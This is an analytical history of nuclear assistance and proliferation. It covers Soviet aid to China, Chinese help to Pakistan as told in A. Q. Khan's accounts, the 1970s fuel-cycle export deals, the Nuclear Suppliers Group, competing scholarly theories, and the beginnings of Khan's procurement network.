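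Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev at first meant the refusal as a warning. Other military aid continued, including the sale of naval vessels and missiles, and in September 1959 he approved sending six more defense specialists. But after the two countries' leaders quarreled in October, Soviet officials delayed equipment and forbade experts to share important data. The experts at the atomic energy institute left in June 1960, and those installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July. By 23 August every Soviet specialist in China's nuclear industry had gone home. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

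### What China had to finish alone

The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear projects, but only nine were complete by September 1960. Mechanical designs were complete or nearly complete for 16 projects, and equipment deliveries for 13. Another nine projects closed because the Soviet equipment and materials they depended on never came.

Enrichment was one area where China had received less help than it needed. The Lanzhou plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through barriers with very fine pores and is an older method than centrifuges. Chinese researchers cited by Shen and Xia found that the Soviet Union had shared advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the diffusion plant or its barriers. China also had to solve many design and production problems alone to build a plant for making reactor fuel.

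The plutonium program was even further behind. China prioritized uranium in April 1960, mainly because construction at Jiuquan had progressed so little, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* Soviet help with reprocessing therefore contributed little to the first Chinese bomb.

China made up for the loss by concentrating its own resources. In July 1961 the party leadership ordered other departments to transfer many people to the nuclear ministry, including 86 senior scientific and technical staff and 14 factory and mine directors and party secretaries. It also told selected factories to put the ministry's orders first. Nie had already recommended gathering more scientific intelligence from capitalist countries. Premier Zhou Enlai agreed that China should buy essential technical material from the West and acquire by "other means" whatever it could not buy.

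China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In July 1959 Zhou had told the nuclear ministry to plan on eight years, but the test came after little more than five. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, and that the Soviet withdrawal may have delayed the test. Both conclusions are plausible. The aid had given China a trained workforce and the beginnings of an industry, which the Soviet Union could not take back. It is much harder to show that China would never have succeeded without the agreements.

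The Soviet Union also lost its influence over the program when it stopped the aid. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to send the sample bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow without leverage. Mao told a party meeting in July 1960 that he was glad not to have Khrushchev's advanced technology, because it would have been "a difficult debt to repay".

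### Why a superpower helped its neighbor

Kroenig's theory predicts that the Soviet Union would have refused China nuclear assistance. It was a superpower that shared a long border with China and could have sent an army across it. Of Kroenig's three conditions for assistance, only a common enemy, the United States, clearly applied.

Kroenig argues that the Soviet Union gave the aid partly because it feared an American attack, which a stronger China might deter. He links this fear to the Jinmen crisis. The fear had some basis, since the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended a nuclear attack on China during an earlier crisis over the islands, in September 1954, though President Eisenhower had refused. The expanded agreement also fits this explanation, because it was signed on 29 September 1958, while China was still shelling Jinmen.

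But the Soviet Union had promised China the sample bomb and the enrichment equipment ten months before the 1958 crisis began. An unfinished plant also could not deter an attack that seemed possible within weeks. Khrushchev could protect China faster by threatening to retaliate with Soviet weapons, and he did. The crisis then turned him against the transfer. Fear of an American attack may have been one reason some of the aid continued in late 1958, but it does not explain the 1957 promise.

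Shen and Xia attribute that decision to Khrushchev's need for Mao's support. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated rivals in the party leadership who had tried to remove him, but he still had enemies at home and needed the backing of other communist parties. In early July he sent a senior colleague to China to ask for Mao's support, and Mao gave it. When China asked again for help with weapons that month, the Soviet government agreed in principle by 22 July, although it had taken more than six months to answer some of China's earlier requests.

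The timing is strong circumstantial evidence for a political bargain, but Shen and Xia cite no document in which Khrushchev says he was repaying Mao. They say only that they "strongly believe" he made the decision personally and for that reason. The historian Victor Gobarev had argued earlier that Khrushchev sincerely believed in world revolution and regarded China as his country's most important ally. Khrushchev could have had both motives.

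China could also offer political support and uranium. It publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. Lewis and Xue argued that the Soviet Union promised full-scale aid in the winter of 1955–56 to get the uranium. Shen and Xia reject this, because the Soviet Union proposed in July 1956 to hand the mines over to China. The historian Austin Jersild describes the same revision differently in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. He writes that China had originally meant to keep its uranium for its own needs but now began exporting it to the Soviet Union. Uranium may therefore have been part of the bargain, even if it was not the deciding factor.

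A defender of Kroenig's theory could also point out that the Soviet Union behaved like a reluctant supplier throughout. It refused at first, limited what it taught and reversed its policy after less than two years. According to one Soviet diplomat, Khrushchev stopped the aid because he feared that China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. This is one of the ways Kroenig expects a powerful state to be harmed when another country gets the bomb. Gobarev adds that Khrushchev realized that Mao might one day use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union.

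So the theory explains the end of Soviet aid better than its beginning. The case also shows that a supplier's later regret is a poor safeguard. Khrushchev's short-term reason to supply China disappeared once his position was secure, but China kept the abilities it had gained. In May 1965, Zhou told military officials that Soviet leaders feared the Chinese bomb, although they were deliberately playing it down.

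### China's turn to supply

China was an unlikely supplier at first. Officially, it would not help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, though it said they had a right to develop their own. It also attacked the NPT as an unequal treaty that let the great powers keep their arsenals. Soon after China's 1964 test, State Department analysts judged it "cautious and indecisive" about nuclear assistance, according to an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016). China turned down Egypt's request for sensitive nuclear help in the 1960s, as the Soviet Union had.

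Pakistan was different because both it and China had hostile relations with India. When the United States stopped selling arms to India and Pakistan during their 1965 war, China became Pakistan's main supplier. American officials believed that China and Pakistan had a secret security understanding. In 1968 they reported that Pakistan had apparently let the Chinese examine its American F-104 fighters, in breach of its agreement with the Pentagon. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Pakistan decided to develop its own nuclear weapons.

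The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, collected 26 American papers from 1965 to 1997 that bear on what happened next. They show that American suspicions grew slowly:

- In July 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance noted that China was starting to offer fuel services and technical help for a Pakistani power reactor.
- In September 1979 an American arms control official told presidential advisers that he did not believe China was helping Pakistan's weapons program.
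- In December 1982 the US embassy in Beijing reported that Chinese officials had refused to give an "unequivocal answer" when asked about such help.
- In June 1983 the State Department concluded that China had helped Pakistan with producing fissile material and possibly with designing a weapon.

Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan* reports that in the late 1970s the CIA had information that China might have given Pakistan a "fairly comprehensive package" of proven weapon design information. The article describes a document that the CIA later released.

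These papers record what American officials believed. They include no Chinese or Pakistani record of a transfer, and censors have removed many of the details. China consistently denied the allegations. In May 1989 one of its diplomats told the embassy that reports of help with Pakistani nuclear weapons were only rumors.

### Khan's account

Khan supplied the details that the American papers lack. Smith and Warrick, in *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, describe narratives by Khan that the Washington Post obtained in 2009 from Simon Henderson, a former journalist who had corresponded with him. By Khan's account, Mao and the Pakistani prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, approved a secret nuclear deal. Jha (2009), in *China's dirty nuke nexus with Pak revealed*, dates the deal to 1976, the year Mao died.

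Khan wrote that in 1982 a Pakistani military transport plane left the western Chinese city of Urumqi with 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in five stainless-steel boxes. That was enough for two bombs and twice what the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. A blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested came with the uranium.

According to a passage quoted in *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, feared an attack like Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981. A number of Pakistan's centrifuges also crashed that year. Zia therefore sent Khan and a general to ask China for bomb material and designs as a reserve in case Pakistan lost its own plant. The passage dates the delivery to 1981, not 1982. Khan also wrote that Pakistan stored the uranium until 1985 and then offered to return it, but that China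 told it to treat the loan as a gift.

Khan's account may be unreliable, because he wrote it while under house arrest for selling nuclear technology and it suited him to show that governments had approved his dealings. The Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear proliferation, warns that the Washington Post could not confirm his separate claim that a Pakistani general had promised Iran nuclear weapons. The Chennai Centre for China Studies' *China as Nuclear Proliferator* calls it puzzling that one of his letters gave the most detail about China and little about Iran or North Korea, and suggests that he meant to implicate Pakistan's political and military leaders.

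On the other hand, Khan liked to take credit for Pakistan's bomb, and saying that the first material and the design came from abroad made his achievement look smaller. He did add that China had sent the uranium at his "personal request".

The weapon design is the part of his account that other evidence supports best, because inspectors later found Chinese-language papers among the design documents that Libya had bought from Khan's network. The National Security Archive considers these papers the first conclusive link between China and Pakistan's weapons program.

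The account of the uranium delivery depends much more heavily on Khan's word. American officials told Smith and Warrick that they had known about the delivery for decades and had once privately confronted China, which denied it. But the State Department's 1983 paper refers only to cooperation on producing fissile material, which could mean help with a plant rather than a delivery of uranium. The date, the quantity and the flight from Urumqi all come from Khan or from people who may have relied on him. If the story is true, it is exceptional. Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* reports that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists knew of no other case in which a nuclear-weapon state had given a non-nuclear country highly enriched uranium for military use.

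Enrichment help seems to have gone in both directions. The 1983 paper reported that Pakistan had sought Chinese help with enrichment, and the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* reports that observers saw Chinese scientists at Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in 1984. Khan wrote that China supplied 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, some of it already slightly enriched, and that Pakistan built a centrifuge plant for China at Hanzhong. These accounts are compatible, because China had experience of handling uranium on a large scale but had built its first plant around gaseous diffusion, while Khan had brought home centrifuge designs stolen in the Netherlands. If Khan was telling the truth, part of what Pakistan gave China in return for its help was stolen technology.

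There is little support for the claim that China tested a bomb on Pakistan's behalf on 26 May 1990, eight years before Pakistan's first acknowledged tests. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* discusses work by two authors who assert this, but none of the American papers in the 2004 collection mentions such a test.

It is also unclear how much time China's help saved. Kahuta produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1982, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *A. Q. Khan*, so Pakistan was already close to making its own material when the Chinese uranium arrived. The design probably mattered more. Kroenig notes that without it Pakistan would have had great difficulty developing the type of weapon it now has.

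### A common enemy and a distracted superpower

China's reasons for helping Pakistan fit Kroenig's second condition well. In 1991 Chinese officials described the Pakistani program to the US embassy as "defensive" and as a check on Indian "hegemonism", which China also opposed. At a conference China hosted in 1992, a minority of Chinese participants argued that nuclear weapons had kept the peace between Washington and Moscow, and that rivals such as India and Pakistan should have the same chance.

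The case fits the theory's first condition less well. China borders Pakistan, so it was not obviously too weak to send troops there, even if high mountains would have made an invasion very difficult. As with France and Israel, the more natural explanation is that China did not want to invade a friend.

American pressure was weak because the United States had more urgent priorities than obstructing the transfer, and China's vulnerability to that pressure had little to do with it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for supplying Afghan rebels. The Carter administration suspended the sanctions it had imposed on Pakistan in spring 1979. The Reagan administration complained quietly about nuclear exports but let the aid continue. China was also a useful partner against the Soviet Union and a possible customer for American reactors.

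### Sales to Algeria, Iran and India

Some of China's other nuclear exports are harder to explain by a common enemy. Kroenig lists Algeria and Iran among the countries China helped, and a State Department briefing paper from about December 1992 also discusses Chinese aid to their nuclear programs. China could not have invaded either country, so the first condition holds, but China and Algeria had no obvious regional enemy in common.

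China maintained that its project in Algeria was under proper IAEA safeguards, but in January 1992 the US embassy reported that a Chinese official had answered a French complaint by saying, "We got caught this time in Algeria, but this will not happen again." The French could not tell whether he meant that China would stop such projects or conceal them better.

The Wisconsin Project's *A New China Syndrome* reports that China secretly sold India at least 130 tons of heavy water through a West German broker between 1982 and 1987, while it was helping Pakistan build a bomb against India. American officials also suspected China of selling Argentina and South Africa uranium and heavy water without safeguards. In 1982, the US embassy thought China was entering the nuclear export business to earn foreign currency.

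Heavy water and uranium supplies fall outside Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance, so these sales do not directly contradict his theory. But they suggest that China's nuclear exporters wanted money as well as allies, and that the government either accepted this or did not control all of them.

### The turn toward restraint

China moved toward the nonproliferation system slowly and made promises that its conduct did not yet match. It joined the IAEA in January 1984, and that month Premier Zhao Ziyang declared in a toast at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. American officials had sought the statement to settle their concern about past aid to Pakistan. The two governments initialed a nuclear trade agreement in April, shortly before the sighting of Chinese scientists at Kahuta.

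Congress responded in 1985 by allowing the sale of American reactors to China only after the president certified that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. No president made that certification for 12 years.

China joined the NPT in March 1992 but still insisted on selling Pakistan a power reactor without requiring safeguards on all of Pakistan's nuclear sites, since the treaty did not oblige it to. In late 1992 the State Department was still worried about "continuing activities" with Pakistan's weapons program. In 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets for enrichment centrifuges, possibly without the central government's knowledge.

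After American protests, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. Intercepted communications suggest that a Chinese state company was still negotiating with Pakistan a few months later, though it is unclear whether the company delivered anything. In 1997 the Clinton administration certified that China's policy had improved, saying it had no direct evidence of Chinese transfers to Pakistan's unsafeguarded program since the pledge. Months later, American intelligence found Chinese companies trying to sell equipment for the Iranian and Pakistani programs. When Washington reported this to Beijing, the Chinese government apparently stopped the sales.

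The change fits Kroenig's expectation that China would become more careful as its military reach grew. Trade could also explain it, since China wanted American reactor technology and American companies wanted to sell it. Trade fits the dates of the pledge and the certification more closely, but both pressures were growing in the same years. By early 2004 China had applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An analysis published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) describes China as a valued member of the IAEA, even as its arsenal grows closer in size to those of Russia and the United States.

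China's restraint did not prevent the spread of what it had already given away. Khan's network began supplying Libya in 1997, the year of the American certification, and later gave Libya the Chinese weapon design.

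## The fuel-cycle sales of the 1970s and the suppliers' agreement to stop them

France secretly helped Israel, and China secretly helped Pakistan. In the mid-1970s, France, West Germany and Italy offered similar technology mostly in the open, as commercial exports, to customers including Pakistan, South Korea, Brazil and Iraq. The technology was for the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants that prepares uranium for reactors and handles it after use, including enrichment and reprocessing plants.

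The United States tried to stop these sales one by one, and also persuaded the main exporters to agree on common rules.

### India's test and the new rules

India called its nuclear test of 18 May 1974 peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) notes that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that a month after the test, Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

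The NPT required safeguards on nuclear exports, but this rule did not mention technology as such, and the treaty did nothing to discourage the sale of sensitive plants. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen exporting states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to work out what the rule covered (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Their list of covered exports left out enrichment and reprocessing technology. France had joined neither the treaty nor the committee, and American officials feared that other exporters would ignore the list if France undercut them.

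In August 1974 Kissinger approved talks among a small group of suppliers. France was the hardest to persuade, because it did not want to join what poorer countries would see as a cartel, but West Germany would not take part without it. In April 1975 Kissinger accepted the French conditions. The group would decide by consensus, meet in secret and leave existing contracts alone. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union then met in London, and by November they had agreed on guidelines for what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each supplier would:

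- obtain a promise from the buyer's government not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion
- export items on an agreed list only under IAEA safeguards
- require the buyer to protect nuclear sites and material physically
- show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants
- control what the buyer passed on to others
- consult the other suppliers about sensitive cases.

The guidelines were not a treaty, and each government applied them itself. Canada had wanted suppliers to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites, not only the imported ones. France refused because this would have imposed the obligations of a treaty it had declined to sign. The word "restraint" also let each seller decide how much was enough.

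The exemption for existing contracts mattered most in the short term. It covered the French sale to Pakistan and the West German sale to Brazil, so Washington had to take them up with each government separately.

### French plants for South Korea and Pakistan

South Korea began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons after 1969, when the Nixon administration told allies to do more for their own defense. It asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) describes how the United States stopped the French sale. Washington first suggested a multinational reprocessing center, but South Korea hoped to play this offer off against the French one, so American officials turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea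 gave up the French plant. The United States threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade.

South Korea started to back down in January 1976, and the deal collapsed that year. France seems to have delivered nothing of importance, and South Korea is not among Kroenig's twelve recipients. South Korean scientists later tried to enrich uranium outside safeguards, in a laboratory built with American help, but they could not make enough for a bomb. The government had given up by 1981.

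Pakistan's deal took longer to undo. France had agreed to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma, on the Indus River, and in August 1976 the Ford administration pressed France to cancel. A British Foreign Office file from 1977, published online as *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), records that Canada had already cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan. France was willing to cancel, but nobody expected Pakistan to agree before its election on 7 March.

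Sources disagree about when France ended the contract. Stewart writes that France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was withdrawing, while the Pakistani newspaper Dawn dates the withdrawal to 1978. France may have decided privately long before it acted. According to US Embassy Vienna's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978), it still refused to announce the cancellation in September 1978 because it feared controversy at home. The State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978) shows that two months later French civil engineers were still working at Chashma and reporting to their government.

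France's cancellation left Pakistan with a partly built plant that one analyst called an "empty shell", although outsiders do not know how much technology France had already handed over, according to the National Security Archive. The Wilson Center reports that Pakistan secretly tried to buy what it needed to finish the plant, and that General Zia complained that relations with the United States were at their "lowest ebb". The cancellation closed one route to fissile material, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment.

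### West Germany's package for Brazil

West Germany and Brazil signed the largest of these deals on 27 June 1975. It provided for eight power reactors over 15 years, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and training. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts its value at about 12 billion Deutschmarks, which made it the largest single export in German history.

American officials doubted that Brazil had a civil reason to want all this. In March 1975 Fred Iklé, who headed the US arms control agency, met the West German ambassador and questioned the economics of reprocessing in a country like Brazil. The State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records him saying that the United States had more than fifty reactors but no reprocessing plant in operation. Both the Ford and Carter administrations objected, but West Germany and Brazil refused to drop the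 sensitive items.

West Germany and Brazil had first wanted to use gas centrifuges, which West Germany was developing with Britain and the Netherlands in a consortium called Urenco. As co-owners of the technology, the British and Dutch could veto the export, and they did. Brazil had to accept the jet nozzle, an experimental German enrichment process, and agreed to help pay for its development (Gall 1976). The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not provide a similar veto over contracts already signed.

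Six of the eight planned reactors never got past the planning stage, and a seventh, Angra-3, was still unfinished in 2025, according to DW's *Controversial German-Brazilian nuclear agreement turns 50* (2025). Only Angra-2 has supplied electricity, starting in 2000 after 24 years of construction. Kroenig nonetheless counts Brazil as a recipient of sensitive help from 1979. The agreement was still in force on its fiftieth anniversary.

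In July 1976 West Germany signed an agreement with Iran that was very similar to its agreement with Brazil, according to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*.

### Italy's laboratories in Iraq

Italy sold Iraq much less, but what it sold is harder to judge. Its nuclear energy commission and a private company, Snia Techint, supplied two nuclear laboratories under a 1978 deal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Italy denies report of Iraq A-weapons deal* (1980), Italian officials insisted that the laboratories could not be used to produce or extract plutonium.

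The Americans were not convinced, and the State Department (1980) warned in a cable that some of the Italian equipment might be directly useful for reprocessing. Italy had already assured Washington that its exports complied with the NPT and the "London agreements", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report on the Italian "nuclear supplies" to Iraq* (1979). That assurance may well have been true. Italy had joined the suppliers' group in 1976, but the group's guidelines called only for safeguards and restraint, and the sale of a laboratory could satisfy both.

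In November 1980 the State Department's *Italian-Iraqi Nuclear Cooperation* (1980) told American diplomats to press Italy's new prime minister, Arnaldo Forlani, to keep his predecessor's assurances and refuse Iraq any help with pilot-scale or commercial reprocessing. Iraq was still negotiating for a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant when Israel bombed Osiraq in June 1981. American pressure and the raid both hindered a bigger sale, and it is difficult to say which mattered more.

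Iraq kept the laboratories, and the CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* judged that it could use its existing facilities to gain experience handling irradiated fuel and do small-scale reprocessing research. The main benefit was therefore tacit knowledge, and export rules written for plants and equipment were badly suited to controlling it.

### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The suppliers published their guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978. By then they had stopped meeting, and the full group did not meet again until March 1991. Stewart traces the break mainly to France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards. The Carter administration also moved its campaign against reprocessing to a separate international study, and France worried that more meetings would offend developing countries.

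The guidelines had a serious gap because they did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. As early as 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that many industries use and centrifuge plants need. Britain moved to control their export in 1978 and separately asked other manufacturing countries to do the same. It avoided the suppliers' group partly because the Soviet Union was a member and might have used the affair to draw Pakistan closer.

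The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War ended the delay. In 1992 the group adopted a list of 67 categories of dual-use goods, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition for new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, which France no longer opposed because it had just decided to join the NPT.

### Gheorghe's market theory

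Gheorghe uses this history to explain why only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, although many more seemed likely to in the 1970s. Her theory has three kinds of actor: buyers that want a bomb or the ability to make one quickly, suppliers that want to sell, and great powers that want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. She calls the great powers "thwarters".

The argument starts with competition. Suppliers mainly want market share, and each sale that one of them makes is a loss to the others. A buyer can exploit this by setting them against each other. The number of ways to choose *r* bidders from *n* suppliers is

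*n*! / (*r*! (*n* − *r*)!)

so a buyer that can approach ten suppliers and invites four at a time has 210 possible combinations. Few buyers would try them all, but the formula shows how quickly a buyer's choices multiply as suppliers enter the market. Even a supplier negotiating alone with a buyer knows that the buyer can go elsewhere.

Competition among suppliers helps a would-be nuclear state in three ways. Lower prices leave it more money for a weapons program. Better products, such as larger reactors, produce more used fuel from which it can extract plutonium. Looser conditions make it easier to divert what it buys to weapons. Romania, which wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, got such generous terms from Canada in the late 1960s that the head of the Canadian reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!"

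India is Gheorghe's main example from the early Cold War. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear program, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. They used the same method on Britain, Canada and France, all NATO allies. Washington had begun selling partly to influence how India used the technology, but it had too many rivals to insist on strict terms.

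Thwarters can prevent this by organizing suppliers into a cartel that bans the most dangerous sales and sets the same safeguards for the rest. Sanctions and military attacks work less well without a cartel, because the buyer can replace what it has lost. Great powers find a cartel easier to run when there are few of them and their rivalry is mild. A single dominant power does not have to coordinate with an equal at all. Gheorghe derives five predictions:

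| Number of great powers | Rivalry between them | Control over suppliers | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slowdown |
| One | None | Very strong | Leveling off |

To test them, she traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons in 1945–74, when the superpowers' rivalry was intense, and two more did in 1975–90, when it was milder. In 1991–2014, when the United States was dominant, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave its up, so the number of nuclear-armed countries did not change.

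The pattern fits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Her list of countries that the nuclear market helped omits two of the first seven, the United States and Britain. Without those two, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years in the first period and every eight years in the second, only a small slowdown. She also treats the Nuclear Suppliers Group as the key instrument after 1975, yet the group held no full meeting for most of the second period. The United States broke up the South Korean deal through direct pressure on the governments involved.

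It is also unclear how much rivalry matters. Hibbs's *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) argues that the group avoided geostrategic confrontation until the 1990s, although relations between the superpowers were tense in the early 1980s. But Britain's reluctance to discuss Pakistan's inverters in front of the Soviet Union is the kind of problem Gheorghe predicts.

Other scholars explain the slowdown differently. Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* that the threat of American sanctions deterred many countries that depended on the United States, and the reviewers in a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) broadly accept his case. Coe adds that the superpowers colluded, since each would have lost influence if both had let their friends build bombs. Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that the effects of American policy are hard to separate from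 those of the supply controls that appeared at the same time. South Korea, for example, faced the loss of its suppliers and the threat of American penalties within the same few months.

### Selling to friends and selling for leverage

Fuhrmann found that civil nuclear trade follows alliances and shared enemies, so price and market share do not account for all of it. The study's data, which cover 1950 to 2000, gave very little support to the idea that suppliers were following nonproliferation norms. Governments seem to have used peaceful nuclear deals to strengthen friendships, much as they used other foreign aid.

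*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) defends the suppliers. After India's test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on the buyer joining nonproliferation agreements, above all the NPT. Case studies suggest that the offer of nuclear technology helped persuade governments to join. Members then had more to lose if they later decided to build a bomb. Whether civil help makes weapons more likely overall is disputed, but it clearly gives the supplier something to withhold. Canada used its reactors in this way as leverage over South Korea.

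These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppliers rarely set such conditions before the Indian test, and about half of the years Fuhrmann studied fall in that period. A government can also choose its customers for political reasons and still require them to sign the NPT.

However, a supplier has less leverage when its customer can buy elsewhere. The United States sold to India in the 1950s partly to restrain it, but failed because India had other sellers. South Korea gave way twenty years later, after Canada, France and the United States had taken a common position. Selling to restrain a customer therefore works best when the other suppliers insist on similar terms.

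### How far money explains the sales

Kroenig found no statistical support for the idea that economic motives drive sensitive assistance, but the sales of the 1970s are the best evidence against the strict claim that they never do. Bandarra identifies three West German interests in the Brazilian deal, none involving a common enemy: strengthening the governing coalition after Chancellor Willy Brandt's resignation, winning a larger share of the nuclear market and making the jet nozzle viable. France demanded compensation before it would abandon the South Korean sale, which also suggests that it valued the contract more as business than as strategy.

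The cases fit Kroenig's condition of independence from a superpower even less well. West Germany relied on American protection and still defied Washington over Brazil. France had its own nuclear weapons and prided itself on its independence, yet it gave up both its reprocessing sales. The size of the Brazilian contract may explain some of the difference.

Kroenig's first condition holds for these sales, because none of the sellers could easily have invaded its customer. A new bomb in Brazil or Pakistan would therefore have threatened the sellers' freedom of action far less than the United States'. This supports the softer version of his finding, that states may sell for profit when the sale does not undermine their own security.

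Gheorghe's theory describes these sellers better, but it assumes without testing that suppliers want market share. It also treats each state as a single actor, although in West Germany the economics and research ministries wanted to transfer more technology to Brazil than the foreign office did. These governments offered the plants largely for money, but which plants they delivered depended more on American pressure.

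### The suppliers in 2026

Gheorghe expected rivalry among several great powers to weaken the cartel and sharply increase proliferation. Her main example was Saudi Arabia, which could turn to China if the United States or Russia attached strict conditions to sales of reactors and enrichment technology. Washington and Moscow might then relax their terms to keep the business.

Rivalry has affected the group's largest decisions. In 2008 the United States persuaded the members to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards rule, although the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test. India has wanted to join ever since, with support from the United States and Russia, but China has blocked its entry, saying in January 2019 that India must first sign the NPT. Pakistan applied in 2016 and has not been admitted either.

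The suppliers still update their control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told a meeting at that year's NPT review conference that it had 48 member governments and that the IAEA had published the group's latest lists on 21 April. The group decides by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States all had to accept the changes. The changes were modest, and the only one listed from the 2025 annual meeting concerned turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand.

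The group's rules remain voluntary, and it has no formal way to enforce them. Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 even though 32 of the 34 members had declared that the shipment would break Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

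## The A. Q. Khan network

In the 1970s, exporting countries wrote rules for nuclear sales that governments approved. A. Q. Khan sold much of the same technology outside those rules. He stole centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, built a buying network for Pakistan's bomb program, and from the 1980s used it to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, calls the network the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever.

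Outsiders know most about Libya's purchases because Libya opened its program to inspectors. Iran disclosed as little as it could, North Korea denied buying anything, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan, who died in 2021. The fullest public account is a 2007 dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. Its chapter *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* covers the sales.

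### The theft from the Netherlands

Khan moved from India to Pakistan in 1952 and to Europe in 1961. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering company that worked for the Dutch partner in the Urenco enrichment consortium. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of joining FDO. He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers let him return many times.

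Pakistan lost a war with India in December 1971, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. After India's nuclear test in May 1974, Khan wrote to Prime Minister Bhutto to offer his services. Late that year he was given German documents on two advanced centrifuges to translate into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days. The Pakistani government told him to stay in Europe and collect what he could, according to Corera's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006).

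Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work because he asked about technical matters outside his job. In October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors dropped the case.

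### Buying for Pakistan

Pakistan lacked the industry to make centrifuges on its own, so it began buying parts from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands. Khan later sent buyers who paid the same companies generously. Corera describes a businessman who asked $1,000 for a part and received $1,500. Fitzpatrick (2007) points out in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that much of this trade was not clearly illegal.

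Khan first worked for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission but quarreled with its managers. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own organization, later named the Khan Research Laboratories. It enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978. Khan claimed that by early 1983 it was producing enough highly enriched uranium for weapons.

Khan's success brought him unusual freedom. Unlike the atomic energy commission, his laboratory did not have to account for its money. According to the IISS, only the president could question what he imported or exported. The laboratory's guards reported to Khan and had orders to keep foreign spies out, not to watch him. Pakistan was also secretly passing weapons to Afghan rebels, so officials were used to unexplained cargo. These arrangements helped Pakistan get the bomb and also allowed Khan to trade on his own account.

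### From importing to exporting

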